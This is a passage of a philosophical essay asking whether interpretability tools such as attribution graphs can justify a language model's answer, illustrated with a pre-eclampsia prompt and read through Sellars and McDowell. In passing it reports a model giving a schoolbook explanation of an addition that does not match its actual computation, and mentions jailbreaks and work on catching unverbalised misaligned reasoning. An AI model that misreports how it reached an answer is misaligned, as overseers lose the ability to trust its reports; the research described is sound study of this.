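# The space of reasons and the realm of law: whether a mechanism can justify a decision

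## Justifying a decision, and what an attribution graph shows

Justifying a decision means showing that it was right, or at least reasonable, while explaining it means showing what brought it about. Suppose one investor buys shares in a company after reading its accounts, and another buys the same shares because the company's name came up in a dream. The accounts and the dream each help explain a purchase, but only the accounts count in favour of buying.

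Philosophers disagree about how deep this difference goes. Wilfrid Sellars, a mid-twentieth-century American philosopher, said that people place a claim in the "space of reasons" when they treat it as justified, unjustified or in need of justification. He, and later John McDowell and Robert Brandom, held that describing causes does not place a claim in that space. People who think this way, called normativists here, hold that facts about justification and correctness do not reduce to causal or other non-normative facts. Naturalists hold that justification and reasons are part of the world that science studies.

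The disagreement bears on whether we can justify an AI's decision by citing the mechanism that produced it, an approach called mechanistic justification. A large language model is a neural network that produces text a small piece at a time. Its rules for producing answers formed during training; nobody wrote them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation inside such a network, and for some answers they can draw a diagram of the internal steps that led to the output. If the normativists are right, even an accurate diagram may be the wrong kind of thing to justify the answer.

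### The pre-eclampsia case

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. One prompt in the study described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of the abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and blood tests showed mildly raised liver enzymes. The prompt then asked which other symptom the doctor should ask about if limited to one.

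The model answered "visual disturbances." Its other likely answer was proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are key indicators of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt did not contain the word "pre-eclampsia."

Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless found features for pre-eclampsia inside the network. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers treat as one unit and usually label with a concept. Some of these features respond most strongly to the word "pre-eclampsia", some to the condition's symptoms, and some to any discussion of the condition. They received input from features for the patient's state. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure and then the remaining symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, were also active. The pre-eclampsia features activated features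 for further symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis, including visual deficits and proteinuria.

When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the features for the associated symptoms became largely inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative gallbladder diagnosis. So the answer about vision depended on the pre-eclampsia features. If the model had associated headache directly with eyesight, with no diagnosis in between, suppressing those features would not have changed the answer.

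Lindsey and colleagues chose an easy case, with textbook symptoms and one obvious candidate diagnosis, and they offer it as a proof of concept. They also warn that it does not mean a model's medical answers can be trusted without a human expert.

### How researchers make the graph

The diagram behind these findings is an attribution graph, which shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and the output, and how strongly. Researchers usually read an attribution graph to find a circuit, a set of features or components whose causal connections carry out a particular computation. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

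Language models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku contain attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, in which large numbers of artificial neurons process the information at each position. Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLP layers with a second network trained to imitate their output. Training penalises this network both for departing from the original output and for using many features at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the network has up to 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at any one position.

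The imitation is rough. On a small 18-layer test model, the best version produced the same next piece of text as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easy ones. For the one prompt under study, the researchers correct the difference by adding "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and by holding the attention patterns fixed as the original model computed them. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

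Next comes the calculation of influence. With the attention patterns and a few other parts held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

*A*(s→t) = *a*(s) × *w*(s→t)

Here *a*(s) is how active the source feature is, *w*(s→t) is the strength of the connection from source to target, and *A*(s→t) is the weight of the arrow between them in the graph. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows' weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pregnancy feature has activity 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a pre-eclampsia feature, so its arrow has weight 2. If the arrows from the blood pressure and headache features have weights 1.2 and 0.3, the total input to the pre-eclampsia feature is 3.5, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

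Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the graph to the nodes and arrows that matter most to the output. At the usual settings, it removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

The researchers then label each feature by looking at passages of text that activate it and deciding what the passages have in common. They put features with related meanings into one group, such as the box marked "pre-eclampsia" in the published diagram. The labels are interpretations and can be wrong. In simple addition, where researchers can check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was actually for "a number ending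 in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

All this describes the stand-in, so the researchers finally test the graph on the original model. They push a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity, or insert features from another prompt, and check whether the effects match the graph. They choose the labels and groups before they measure the effects. In the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

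### How much the method captures

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture a small fraction of what happens in the model.

Some of the gaps follow from how the method works. Because it holds attention patterns fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the text and ignored another. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for the year in which the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Their graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that comes after "(b)", but didn't show how the model had determined that 1945 was correct. They found three features that appear to respond to the correct option only after further investigation. In another case, a disguised request for malware, nearly all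 the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could trace the computation no further. The graph also omits inactive features, although an answer sometimes depends on one feature having suppressed another. When the researchers compared the predicted and actual effects of their interventions, the predictions were reasonably good a few layers later and much worse many layers later.

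Later work has narrowed several of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the grouping and description of features, which researchers had previously done by reading examples. Its system writes and scores a description of each group, and it found a group responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets harmful advice out of a model despite its training.

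A larger change came in 2026, when researchers traced circuits directly on a model's own neurons instead of on a stand-in. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora and colleagues, 2026) did this and showed that neurons are as sparse a set of units as learned features are. Earlier work had mostly looked at what makes neurons fire, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what they contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described briefly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that had turned them away from neurons, though he presents this as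 a working hypothesis. If it holds up, there is much less reason to worry that a graph describes an imitation rather than the model, though the graph's labels would still be interpretations.

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less weight on reverse-engineering whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a shift towards nearer-term safety work, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so an overseer can learn less from the text they produce.

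Even if the technical problems were solved and the graph of the pre-eclampsia answer were complete and correct, it would still be an open question what kind of reason the graph provides for the answer.

### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative, motivating and explanatory reasons, and the pre-eclampsia case has a candidate for each.

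A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or action, whether or not anyone acts on it. The patient is 30 weeks pregnant and has a blood pressure of 162/98. These facts are a normative reason to ask about her vision, and would be even if nobody had noticed them. Normative reasons can also compete. There is a reason to ask about her appetite, since she may have a gallbladder disorder. The doctor can ask only one question, so the case for asking about vision has to outweigh the case for asking about appetite.

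A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent believed or acted. If a doctor thinks "this is probably pre-eclampsia" and therefore asks about vision, her motivating reason is that the patient probably has pre-eclampsia. Whether a language model acts in light of any consideration is disputed. If it does, the natural candidate here is the same one.

An explanatory reason is whatever explains why something happened, including causes that nobody took into account. One explanatory reason for the model's answer is that the pre-eclampsia features were active and raised the probability of the word "visual". Another, presumably, is that its training data included medical texts that use the word when discussing pre-eclampsia.

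The encyclopedia uses Shakespeare's Othello to show how these can separate. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her infidelity cannot count in favour of anything. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. The same can happen on a ward. Suppose a nurse has typed another patient's blood pressure into the record, and the pregnant woman's own pressure is normal. The doctor still asks about vision because of the high reading. The doctor's belief about the reading explains her question, but the patient has no high reading to count in favour of asking it. Some philosophers would add that the doctor had a "subjective" reason, since she acted sensibly on what she believed, and that this is why people would call her question reasonable even after the mistake was discovered.

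The example also shows a difference between considerations and states. Othello thinks about what Desdemona has done, not about his own beliefs, and the doctor likewise thinks about the patient. Only a minority of philosophers of action now hold the once-dominant view that motivating reasons are mental states of the agent, partly because of an argument by Jonathan Dancy. He argued that a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could also be a good reason. A state of believing is not the sort of thing that favours an action, though what a person believes may be. An active feature is a state of the network, but its label, "pre-eclampsia", names something about the patient, so it is easy to confuse the two when reading a graph. An arrow from "high blood pressure" to "pre-eclampsia" records that activity in one part of the network increased activity in another, although it looks like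 an inference that a doctor might draw.

Interpretability research may help identify which internal states could serve as motivating reasons. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by researchers at Anthropic in July 2026, describes a small set of internal representations that a model can report, hold in mind on instruction and use in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of processing that it cannot report. The researchers found the set by measuring, across a thousand prompts, which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. When they suppressed this set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Representations in the set are at least somewhat like considerations a person is aware of, while those outside it seem more like causes a person is unaware of, such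 as a hidden bias. The finding concerns function, and the researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

### Two questions about one answer

Someone who reads the model's suggestion may ask why the model said it, but the doctor at the bedside asks why she should accept it.

An attribution graph gives a causal account of why the model produced its output. The account is partial but testable, and the suppression experiment confirmed its central claim. Such an account is often more reliable than the model's own explanation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and then to explain how it got 95. The model described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph instead showed one pathway estimating that the sum was near 92 and another computing that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. *Detecting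 Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tests for such mismatches between text and computation by building small circuit graphs for selected sentences of a model's written reasoning.

The schoolbook method was therefore a false explanation of the answer 95, but it was a good justification, because anyone who doubts that 36 and 59 make 95 can work through it and be convinced. The true mechanism could also convince a doubter, but only one who already knows that the sum is near 92, that it ends in 5, and that no other number fits. Those are facts of arithmetic that the doubter does not learn from the graph.

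The diagnosis has the same structure. The reasons to ask about vision are the patient's condition and the medical fact that visual disturbances can signal severe pre-eclampsia. A doctor who finds the graph reassuring is drawing on her own knowledge of that fact. The mistyped blood pressure shows this more clearly. The network receives only the text of the prompt, so the graph would be the same, node for node, whether the reading belonged to this patient or to another, even though the strength of the case for asking about this patient's vision depends on whose reading it was.

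The graph can still be relevant to the doctor. Another medical prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* described a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues consider this an excellent question because it helps distinguish heart failure from an acute blockage of the heart's blood supply. But in the graph, the features for the acute condition received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. A doctor who knew this might still ask about chest pain on her own judgement, but she would have less reason to rely on the model with the next patient, whose case she might understand less well.

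Some researchers have begun to use attribution graphs this way, as evidence about whether to accept an answer. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies systems that fetch documents and answer from them. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs, while unfaithful answers tended to have fragmented ones. The paper therefore introduces a classifier designed to estimate whether an answer is faithful from the graph's structure alone, without labels or knowledge of the subject. A naturalist who thinks a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it can take such a result as contributing directly to justification. A normativist can accept the same result but compare it to a good track record, which gives the doctor a reason to trust the source but not the reason why she should ask this patient about vision in particular.

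## Sellars on why calling something knowledge is not describing it

A good track record gives people a reason to trust a source. Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) asked what more it takes for the source to know what it reports. His main example is someone who looks at a green object and says "This is green." In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the published form of three lectures he gave in London that March, Sellars argues that reliability alone does not make this report knowledge. The phrase "space of reasons" comes from his explanation of what else is needed.

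### The Myth of the Given

A woman who thinks the bus has gone may explain that the stop is empty, and if asked why she thinks that, she may say she can see it. Many philosophers have held that chains of reasons like this one must end in something that needs no further support. The Given is this supposed end point, something that justifies beliefs merely by being present to the mind, such as a patch of red in someone's visual field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, the Given must be able to support other beliefs. Its own standing must also not depend on anything else the person knows, or the chain would not end there.

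Sellars thinks that nothing can be both independent of other knowledge and able to support a belief, and that belief in the Given is therefore a myth. A sensation of red, understood simply as an effect of light on the eye and brain, is independent of other knowledge, since a newborn baby can have one without having learned anything. But it cannot support a belief, because only something that can be true or false can serve as a premise, and a sensation in this sense is neither. The awareness *that* something is red can support a belief. But it requires the ability to classify things as red, which has to be learned, and Sellars argues that this ability involves a good deal of other knowledge.

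He thinks philosophers missed the problem because they ran the two together. His first target is the sense-datum theory, popular in the early twentieth century, on which a perceiver is directly aware of private items such as colour patches. Its classical supporters were committed to three claims:

- A: Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- B: Nobody has to learn to sense such patches.
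- C: People do have to learn to know that a thing is of a certain kind.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. Without A, sensing is an event that perceptual knowledge may require but that is not itself knowledge. Without B, sense data have little to do with itches, tickles and afterimages, which were supposed to be familiar examples of them and which nobody learns to have. Giving up C goes against the empiricists' own view that people acquire their concepts. Sellars calls the sense datum a "mongrel" of two ideas. One is the scientist's sensation, which helps explain why a person can seem to see a red triangle when there is none. The other is the philosopher's basic piece of knowledge, which serves as evidence for everything else.

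Sellars accepts that sensations exist and that they help cause beliefs about what people see. He also accepts that people know things by looking, without inferring them. His argument does not assume that the Given must be certain, so a foundation of merely probable beliefs faces the same difficulty.

Sellars examines the candidates for the Given one at a time, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his argument as a serious challenge to the Given and not as a final refutation. The encyclopedia's reconstruction of the argument also assumes that if one piece of knowledge presupposes another, it depends on the other for its justification. A defender of foundations can reject this assumption. Perhaps, the defender can say, a person has to know many things before she can have the concept of red, but once she has it, the look of a tomato is enough to justify her belief that it is red.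 Sellars's discussion of "This is green" can be read as his answer to this objection.

### When a reliable report is not yet knowledge

In section 32 of the essay, Sellars notes that statements seem to get their credibility in two ways. "2 + 2 = 4" is credible no matter who says it or when, while "This is green" is credible only when it comes about in the right way, in the right circumstances. This raises the question of how those circumstances give the report its authority.

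One traditional answer is that the speaker is correctly following the rules for the words "this", "is" and "green". But following a rule involves more than fitting a regularity, since thunder regularly comes after lightning without following a rule. Someone who follows the rule "call green things green" must first be aware that the thing in front of her is green, and speak because of that awareness. The awareness would then need an authority of its own that does not come from language, so this answer brings back the Given.

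Sellars therefore tries an account that assumes no prior awareness. Suppose a man called Jones has acquired a tendency, in standard conditions, to say "This is green" if and only if he is looking at something green. His reports are like the readings of a thermometer, a comparison that Robert Brandom later developed. In section 35, Sellars names two hurdles that such reports must clear to express knowledge.

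First, the report must have authority. Jones's habit can give it that authority, because anyone who knows about the habit can infer from his words that something green is there. Sellars adds that the report can be correct without being a correct *action*. It is enough that it belongs to a general way of behaving that a community has good reason to encourage.

The second hurdle, which Sellars calls "the decisive one", is that Jones must himself recognise the report's authority. If that authority consists in people being able to infer from his words that a green object is present, he must be able to make that inference too. To do so, he needs the concepts of green and of saying "This is green", and some idea of what standard conditions are. He must also know that in those conditions such reports are reliable signs of green things.

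Suppose Jones calls the white wall green because someone has put a green bulb in his lamp. The habit alone doesn't enable him to question what he has said. If he also understands how lighting affects colour reports, he can take the claim back and say that the wall only looks green.

A reliabilist, who thinks a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, will reject the second hurdle. Sellars's direct argument for it is that if there is no connection between making a statement and its authority, the statement may express conviction but hardly knowledge. A reliabilist can reply that the reliable habit is such a connection. Sellars's better argument is that the thermometer is reliable yet knows nothing. But that shows only that knowledge takes more than reliable responses. The reliabilist can say that the thermometer lacks beliefs, and that Jones, who has them, needs no views about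 his own reliability. The dispute over whether a good track record is enough to justify a claim is largely a dispute about this second hurdle.

### The regress and section 36

The second hurdle also seems to make knowledge impossible to acquire. Jones cannot know by looking that a thing is green unless he already knows that his colour reports are reliable. Presumably he learned that from earlier cases in which he said "green" and the thing was green. But to know about those cases by observation, he would already have had to know that his reports were reliable. The same requirement would apply to any still earlier cases, so a child could never start acquiring knowledge this way.

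Sellars replies that this objection rests on a mistaken idea of what people do when they say that Jones knows something. They are placing his state in "the logical space of reasons", the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than giving an "empirical description" of it. Someone who says that Jones knows the thing is green credits him with a right to the claim and the ability to back it up.

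Sellars uses this in section 37 to stop the regress. Suppose that at age two, Jones says "green" while looking at grass, and his parents smile and repeat the word. He does not yet know that the grass is green. Years later, when he has the concepts, he remembers the grass and what he said, and can offer the episode as evidence that his colour reports are reliable. Sellars requires only that Jones *now* knows that such things happened, not that he knew it at the time. His early utterances may have sounded exactly like the later ones without expressing knowledge.

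This removes the regress, but it is less convincing as an account of what ordinary people can do. Few adults could cite particular occasions on which they named a colour correctly, and Sellars admits in passing that he is oversimplifying. A weaker requirement might serve him as well, such as a general, well-supported understanding of when one's eyes can be trusted.

The account also seems to leave no room for knowledge in animals and infants. McDowell partly defends it in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*. He argues that an animal running from a predator is responding to a real reason to run, but cannot step back and ask whether it *ought* to run. In his view, responding to a reason as a reason takes language, though he sees a kinship between this and what the animal does. Sellars later softened his position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by his late essay "Mental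 Events" he allowed that animals can get from "smoke here" to "fire nearby", though they lack the general principle that where there is smoke there is fire.

In section 38, Sellars applies this argument to the picture of knowledge as a building on foundations. General claims rest on observations, but observations also rest on general claims, since nobody can make an observation knowledgeably without knowing when observers are reliable. He thinks empirical knowledge is rational because it is self-correcting and can put "any claim in jeopardy, though not *all* at once."

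### The comparison with ethics

Sellars stated this view much earlier in the essay, in section 5, where he says it is "a radical mistake" to think that epistemic facts, such as the fact that someone knows something, can be fully analysed into facts of other kinds. He compares this mistake to the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, a name G. E. Moore used in 1903 for attempts to define "good" as some natural property, such as being pleasant. Moore pointed out that even if everyone agrees that a thing is pleasant, it still makes sense to ask whether it is good.

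Similarly, suppose tests show that Jones's colour reports are right 99 times in 100. We can still ask whether he is entitled to make them. The answer may obviously be yes, but the question is now about what Jones has a right to claim rather than how often his reports are right.

People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists found out that it was, so a question can make sense even when the two things it asks about are the same. A naturalist may think that justification will likewise turn out to be a fact about a claim's causes. Sellars therefore needs more than the comparison with Moore to explain what people are doing when they call a claim justified, if they are not simply reporting such a fact.

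McDowell points out that Sellars uses "epistemic" to cover much more than knowledge, including a thing's looking red to someone and even the thought of a "celestial city", which may not exist. So the claim in section 36 extends to any state with conceptual content, and saying that a doctor is *thinking of* pre-eclampsia, rightly or wrongly, already places her in the space of reasons. McDowell also says that "empirical description" was a poor choice of words. It is a fact that Jones knows something, and people often learn such facts by experience, so it is odd to say that they are not describing him when they state them.

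Sellars came close to conceding this second point himself. He later discussed, in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), a person who wants to do one thing, thinks it is his duty to do another and is forced to do a third. To say this of someone, he wrote, *is* to describe him, "but one does something more." The defensible version of his thesis is therefore that calling a claim knowledge does more than describe it.

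### Two images of human beings

Sellars still says in the 1956 essay that in "describing and explaining the world", science is "the measure of all things". He was even prepared to say that the coloured objects of common sense do not exist, at least as common sense conceives of them.

In his 1962 essay, Sellars tries to reconcile this with what he had said about knowledge. He distinguishes two pictures of human beings in the world. The manifest image is the picture in which people first came to think of themselves as people, and it contains persons who think, act and answer to standards. It includes careful observation and statistics, so it is not naive, but it does not explain what people can perceive by postulating things they cannot, such as molecules and fields. The scientific image is the picture that this method of explanation produces. Each is supposed to be complete, and Sellars wants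 to fuse them as a viewer fuses the two pictures in a stereoscope.

Sellars thinks thoughts can be fitted into the scientific image fairly easily. When a chess match is reported by telegraph, readers learn that a player has moved a pawn, but not whether the pawn is wood or ivory, or how big it is. They understand the move by its role in the game. Sellars believes people understand thoughts in a similar way, by their role in reasoning, perceiving and acting, so nothing in principle prevents thoughts from being processes in the brain. He already found the comparison with computer circuits helpful in 1962. He thought sensations were much harder to fit in, but for reasons that have little to do with norms.

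Sellars thinks the framework of persons cannot be rebuilt in scientific terms. To regard someone as a person is to see oneself and that person as bound by rights and duties, and no statement about what *is* the case amounts to one about what *ought* to be. He says rebuilding it is logically impossible, though he only hints at the proof.

He explains it by distinguishing describing from intending. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who says "I shall eat a light dinner later" may be making a prediction, because he knows his cupboards are nearly empty. Or he may be expressing an intention, in which case he is not describing anything, even himself. On Sellars's account, a community's basic standards of what is correct and incorrect are shared intentions of the form "We shall do this in circumstances like these." To think such a thought is "to rehearse an intention"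 and not to classify or explain, so the language of persons can be added to the scientific image without contradicting it. Klemick, in *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism*, reads Sellars's ethics this way, taking "ought" statements to express collective intentions.

This is also how Sellars avoids the conclusion that norms belong to a separate, non-physical realm. Karl Popper had argued for dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct, by claiming that the relation between a name and what it names cannot be defined in causal terms. In *A Note on Popper's Argument for Dualism*, Sellars accepts this claim but denies that dualism follows. It would follow if statements about meaning described a relation, but he thinks they instead tell a listener how people use one expression by offering another with the same use.

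Shared intentions may seem a weak basis for standards of evidence, because dreams would still be bad evidence about share prices even if a whole community intended to treat them as a guide. Sellars's best reply is that the relevant community is all rational beings, rather than any particular group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he found it plausible that anyone who thinks of herself as rational thereby accepts standards of belief that bind rational beings in general. This reply would rule out treating dreams as evidence about share prices, but it depends heavily on the idea of being rational, which is itself normative.

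### Pattern-governed behaviour

If standards exist only among creatures that recognise them, there should be some account of how a creature comes to recognise them. As early as 1949, in *Language, Rules and Behavior*, Sellars set out to study how people judge arguments valid and claims well founded from the standpoint of behaviourist psychology. His most developed answer uses the idea of pattern-governed behaviour.

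In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) defines pattern-governed behaviour as behaviour that shows a pattern because something has selectively reinforced the tendency to produce it, not because anyone producing it intends the pattern. The "language" of bees is his example of a pattern that arose by natural selection. Trainers can also bring about patterns, and can do so for reasons.

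Here he distinguishes rules about how an agent should act (*ought-to-dos*) from rules only about how things should be (*ought-to-bes*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an ought-to-be is that dogs ought to come when their owners call. A dog cannot obey this rule, because it does not know the rule exists. But its owner can reason that the dog ought to come, that it will come only if she trains it, and that she therefore ought to train it. The rule then helps explain why the dog comes, because the owner had it in mind when she trained the dog.

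Sellars thinks that children learn to talk in much the same way. When a child first says "This is red", her utterance can be correct or incorrect without being an action, just as feeling sorry for someone who is bereaved can be. Parents know how the words ought to work, and they encourage and correct the child until she uses them that way. She learns to respond to objects with words, to move from one sentence to others that follow from it, and to do what she says she will.

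Even adult reasoning remains pattern-governed. In one of Sellars's examples, two men start from "All men are mortal" and arrive at "No non-mortals are men". Jones infers the second statement directly from the first. Smith reflects that if he is entitled to the first, he is entitled to the second, and only then states the second. Only Jones is making the inference. Smith is reasoning about what he may say, which already relies on inferences like Jones's. If every inference first required a decision to apply a rule, nobody could start reasoning.

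Once the child learns to talk about talk, she can criticise what others say and what she says herself, and can train other people. This adds detail to the story of Jones and the grass. He acquired his habits one at a time through ordinary causes, and when he had enough of them, suitably connected, it became right to say that he *knew* things.

The account explains how norms are passed on better than how they began, because the trainers in it already have them. The example of the bees shows that a pattern of behaviour can arise without trainers, but it does not show that a standard can. In the 1962 essay, Sellars predicts that the step from animal behaviour to conceptual thought, which looks like an absolute break within the manifest image, will prove to be a "reducible difference" in the scientific one. He does not supply the history that would support this prediction. Gauker (2025) objects,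 more basically, that Sellars never makes clear what the rule-governed moves are, although his whole theory of meaning depends on them.

### Irreducible in meaning, reducible in causes

In his 2007 book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Wilfrid Sellars*, the philosopher James O'Shea says that for Sellars, normative phenomena are "conceptually irreducible and yet causally reducible" to the physical processes that make them up. They are conceptually, or logically, irreducible because no statement about causes means the same as "this is justified". They are causally reducible because science could in principle explain, without normative words, why people adopt standards, follow them and hold each other to them.

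A psychologist might, for instance, fully explain why the members of some group say "We shall keep our promises" and why they usually keep them. But she would not thereby make a promise or join in their intention, and her explanation would not express that intention as their sentence does.

Later philosophers have tended to take up one half of Sellars's view or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "right-wing" Sellarsians, who stress his scientific realism, from "left-wing" ones, who stress that norms are social and irreducible. The right-wing Sellarsians include Paul and Patricia Churchland, Ruth Millikan and Jay Rosenberg, while Richard Rorty, McDowell and Brandom belong to the left. The Churchlands took from Sellars the idea that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is like a scientific theory, and concluded that neuroscience might one day replace it. Sellars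 was not persuaded, because he thought such talk does more than describe and explain, and that people could not act as agents without it.

O'Shea's reading keeps both halves, but they are in tension. If McDowell is right that "Jones knows this is green" states a fact, and if science is the measure of all facts, then we should be able to state this one in scientific terms. Sellars has to say either that the normative part of the sentence does not strictly state a fact, or that science is not the measure of every fact. His talk of shared intentions suggests the first answer. McDowell chooses the second, and contrasts the space of reasons with what he calls the realm of law.

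On either answer, we could have a full causal account of Jones. Neuroscientists could trace how light entering his eye leads him to speak, and a record of his childhood could show which of his early attempts his parents encouraged. Together these might explain why he says "This is green" and why he is nearly always right. They would also bear on whether his report is justified, since its authority rests on his reliability. But someone who concludes from all this that he is entitled to say it has taken a further step, and we can ask for her reasons.

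## McDowell on rational explanation and explanation by natural law

Jones can explain why he called something green by saying that he sees its colour, and a neuroscientist can explain it by tracing signals from his eye. McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) is about how these two kinds of explanation differ and how both can be true of the same natural creature.

Suppose the water in a pipe freezes and the pipe bursts. A plumber explains this with the generalisation that water expands as it freezes and pipes of this kind split under the pressure. A neighbour drained her pipes before going away because she had heard that a frost was coming. Her action makes sense in a different way, because it was the sensible thing to do given what she had heard.

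McDowell uses "realm of law" to mean nature as natural science explains it, by bringing events under laws, as the plumber does. The woman's explanation belongs in the space of reasons. Macdonald quotes McDowell's wording of the contrast in *The Two Natures*. Scientists present an event as an instance "of how things generally tend to happen." Someone who gives a rational explanation shows that a thought or action is as it "rationally ought to be," or close to it. That qualification allows for mistakes, since draining the pipes still makes sense if the woman misheard the forecast.

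We respond to exceptions differently in the two kinds of explanation. If a pipe stays whole on a night when the plumber expected it to burst, he looks for something he missed or gives up his generalisation, and nobody thinks the pipe went wrong. But if the woman expects a frost, dreads a flood and has an hour to spare, yet leaves her pipes full, people may well conclude that she went wrong.

### Why rational explanation is of its own kind

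McDowell holds that rational explanation is *sui generis*, meaning that we cannot reconstruct it from the concepts we use to describe the realm of law. He argues that concepts such as belief, unlike the concept of freezing, serve to place a person's thoughts and actions in relation to reasons. When we say that someone believes a frost is coming, we are also saying something about what they have reason to do, what else they ought to accept and what should change their mind.

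Even Crispin Wright, a severe critic of McDowell, agrees with him here. In *Human Nature?*, a 1996 review of the book, Wright considers what would follow if researchers identified a person's beliefs and desires with states of her brain. Suppose they found the states that are the woman's beliefs about frost and pipes, and traced how these made her open the drain valve. In Wright's view, they would have identified the items involved without reducing the rational explanation to the causal one. Her action is reasonable because *a frost is coming* supports *the pipes may burst*. In a neuroscientific description, neither state is identified as a belief that something is so, and the support between them is left out.

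That is a good argument against replacing one vocabulary with the other, but a weaker one for there being two kinds of fact. A naturalist can reply that a brain state is a belief about frost because of its causes, effects or history, and that a richer science would include these. Jerry Fodor, who reviewed the book, spent much of his career on a theory of this sort. McDowell does not claim to have ruled such theories out. According to *Cogito and Homo sapiens*, a thesis chapter that defends him, he holds only that they are a less satisfying way out of the puzzle than his own.

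### Excuses and justifications

McDowell starts from a puzzle about experience. If a hypnotist makes a man believe that a cat is asleep in the next room, nobody can blame the man for the belief, but he has no reason for it, even if there is one there. McDowell says the man has an "exculpation", an excuse rather than a justification. McDowell argues that if the world only causes people to have beliefs, then everyone who looks at a cat is in the hypnotised man's position.

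McDowell thinks philosophers have swung between two bad responses to this. One is the Myth of the Given, which Sellars attacked. The other is Donald Davidson's view that only a belief can justify another belief, and that experience merely causes some beliefs. McDowell's main worry about Davidson's view is that if what people see and hear never gives them reasons for what they think, it becomes hard to understand how their thoughts could be about the world at all. He is less worried that their beliefs might all be false.

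McDowell's own solution is that experience already involves concepts. Someone who looks into the room sees *that the cat is asleep*, which is also what she may go on to judge. She doesn't choose whether to use her concepts of cats and sleep in seeing this, but she can still decline to believe what she seems to see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal.

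People also bear some responsibility for the concepts involved in how they see things. McDowell gives an example in his replies to a 1999 colloquium in Münster, published in *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek 2000). A man who has lost his faith in the Salem witch trials may reproach himself for having once seen certain women as witches. He could not help seeing them that way at the time, but he ought not to have had the concept that made him do so.

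Wright suspects that McDowell models seeing too closely on inferring. When one belief supports another, both must have content. But a belief that someone forms by looking may not need a separate item to support it, and it may be enough that she justifiably takes her eyesight to be working properly. If he is right, evidence of how well a faculty works bears on justification more directly than McDowell allows. It would still do so through the person's grounds for trusting the faculty, which is close to what Sellars required of Jones. Wright also objects that McDowell's account fits pain badly, since a baby can be in pain without having the concept of pain.

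### Reasons can be causes

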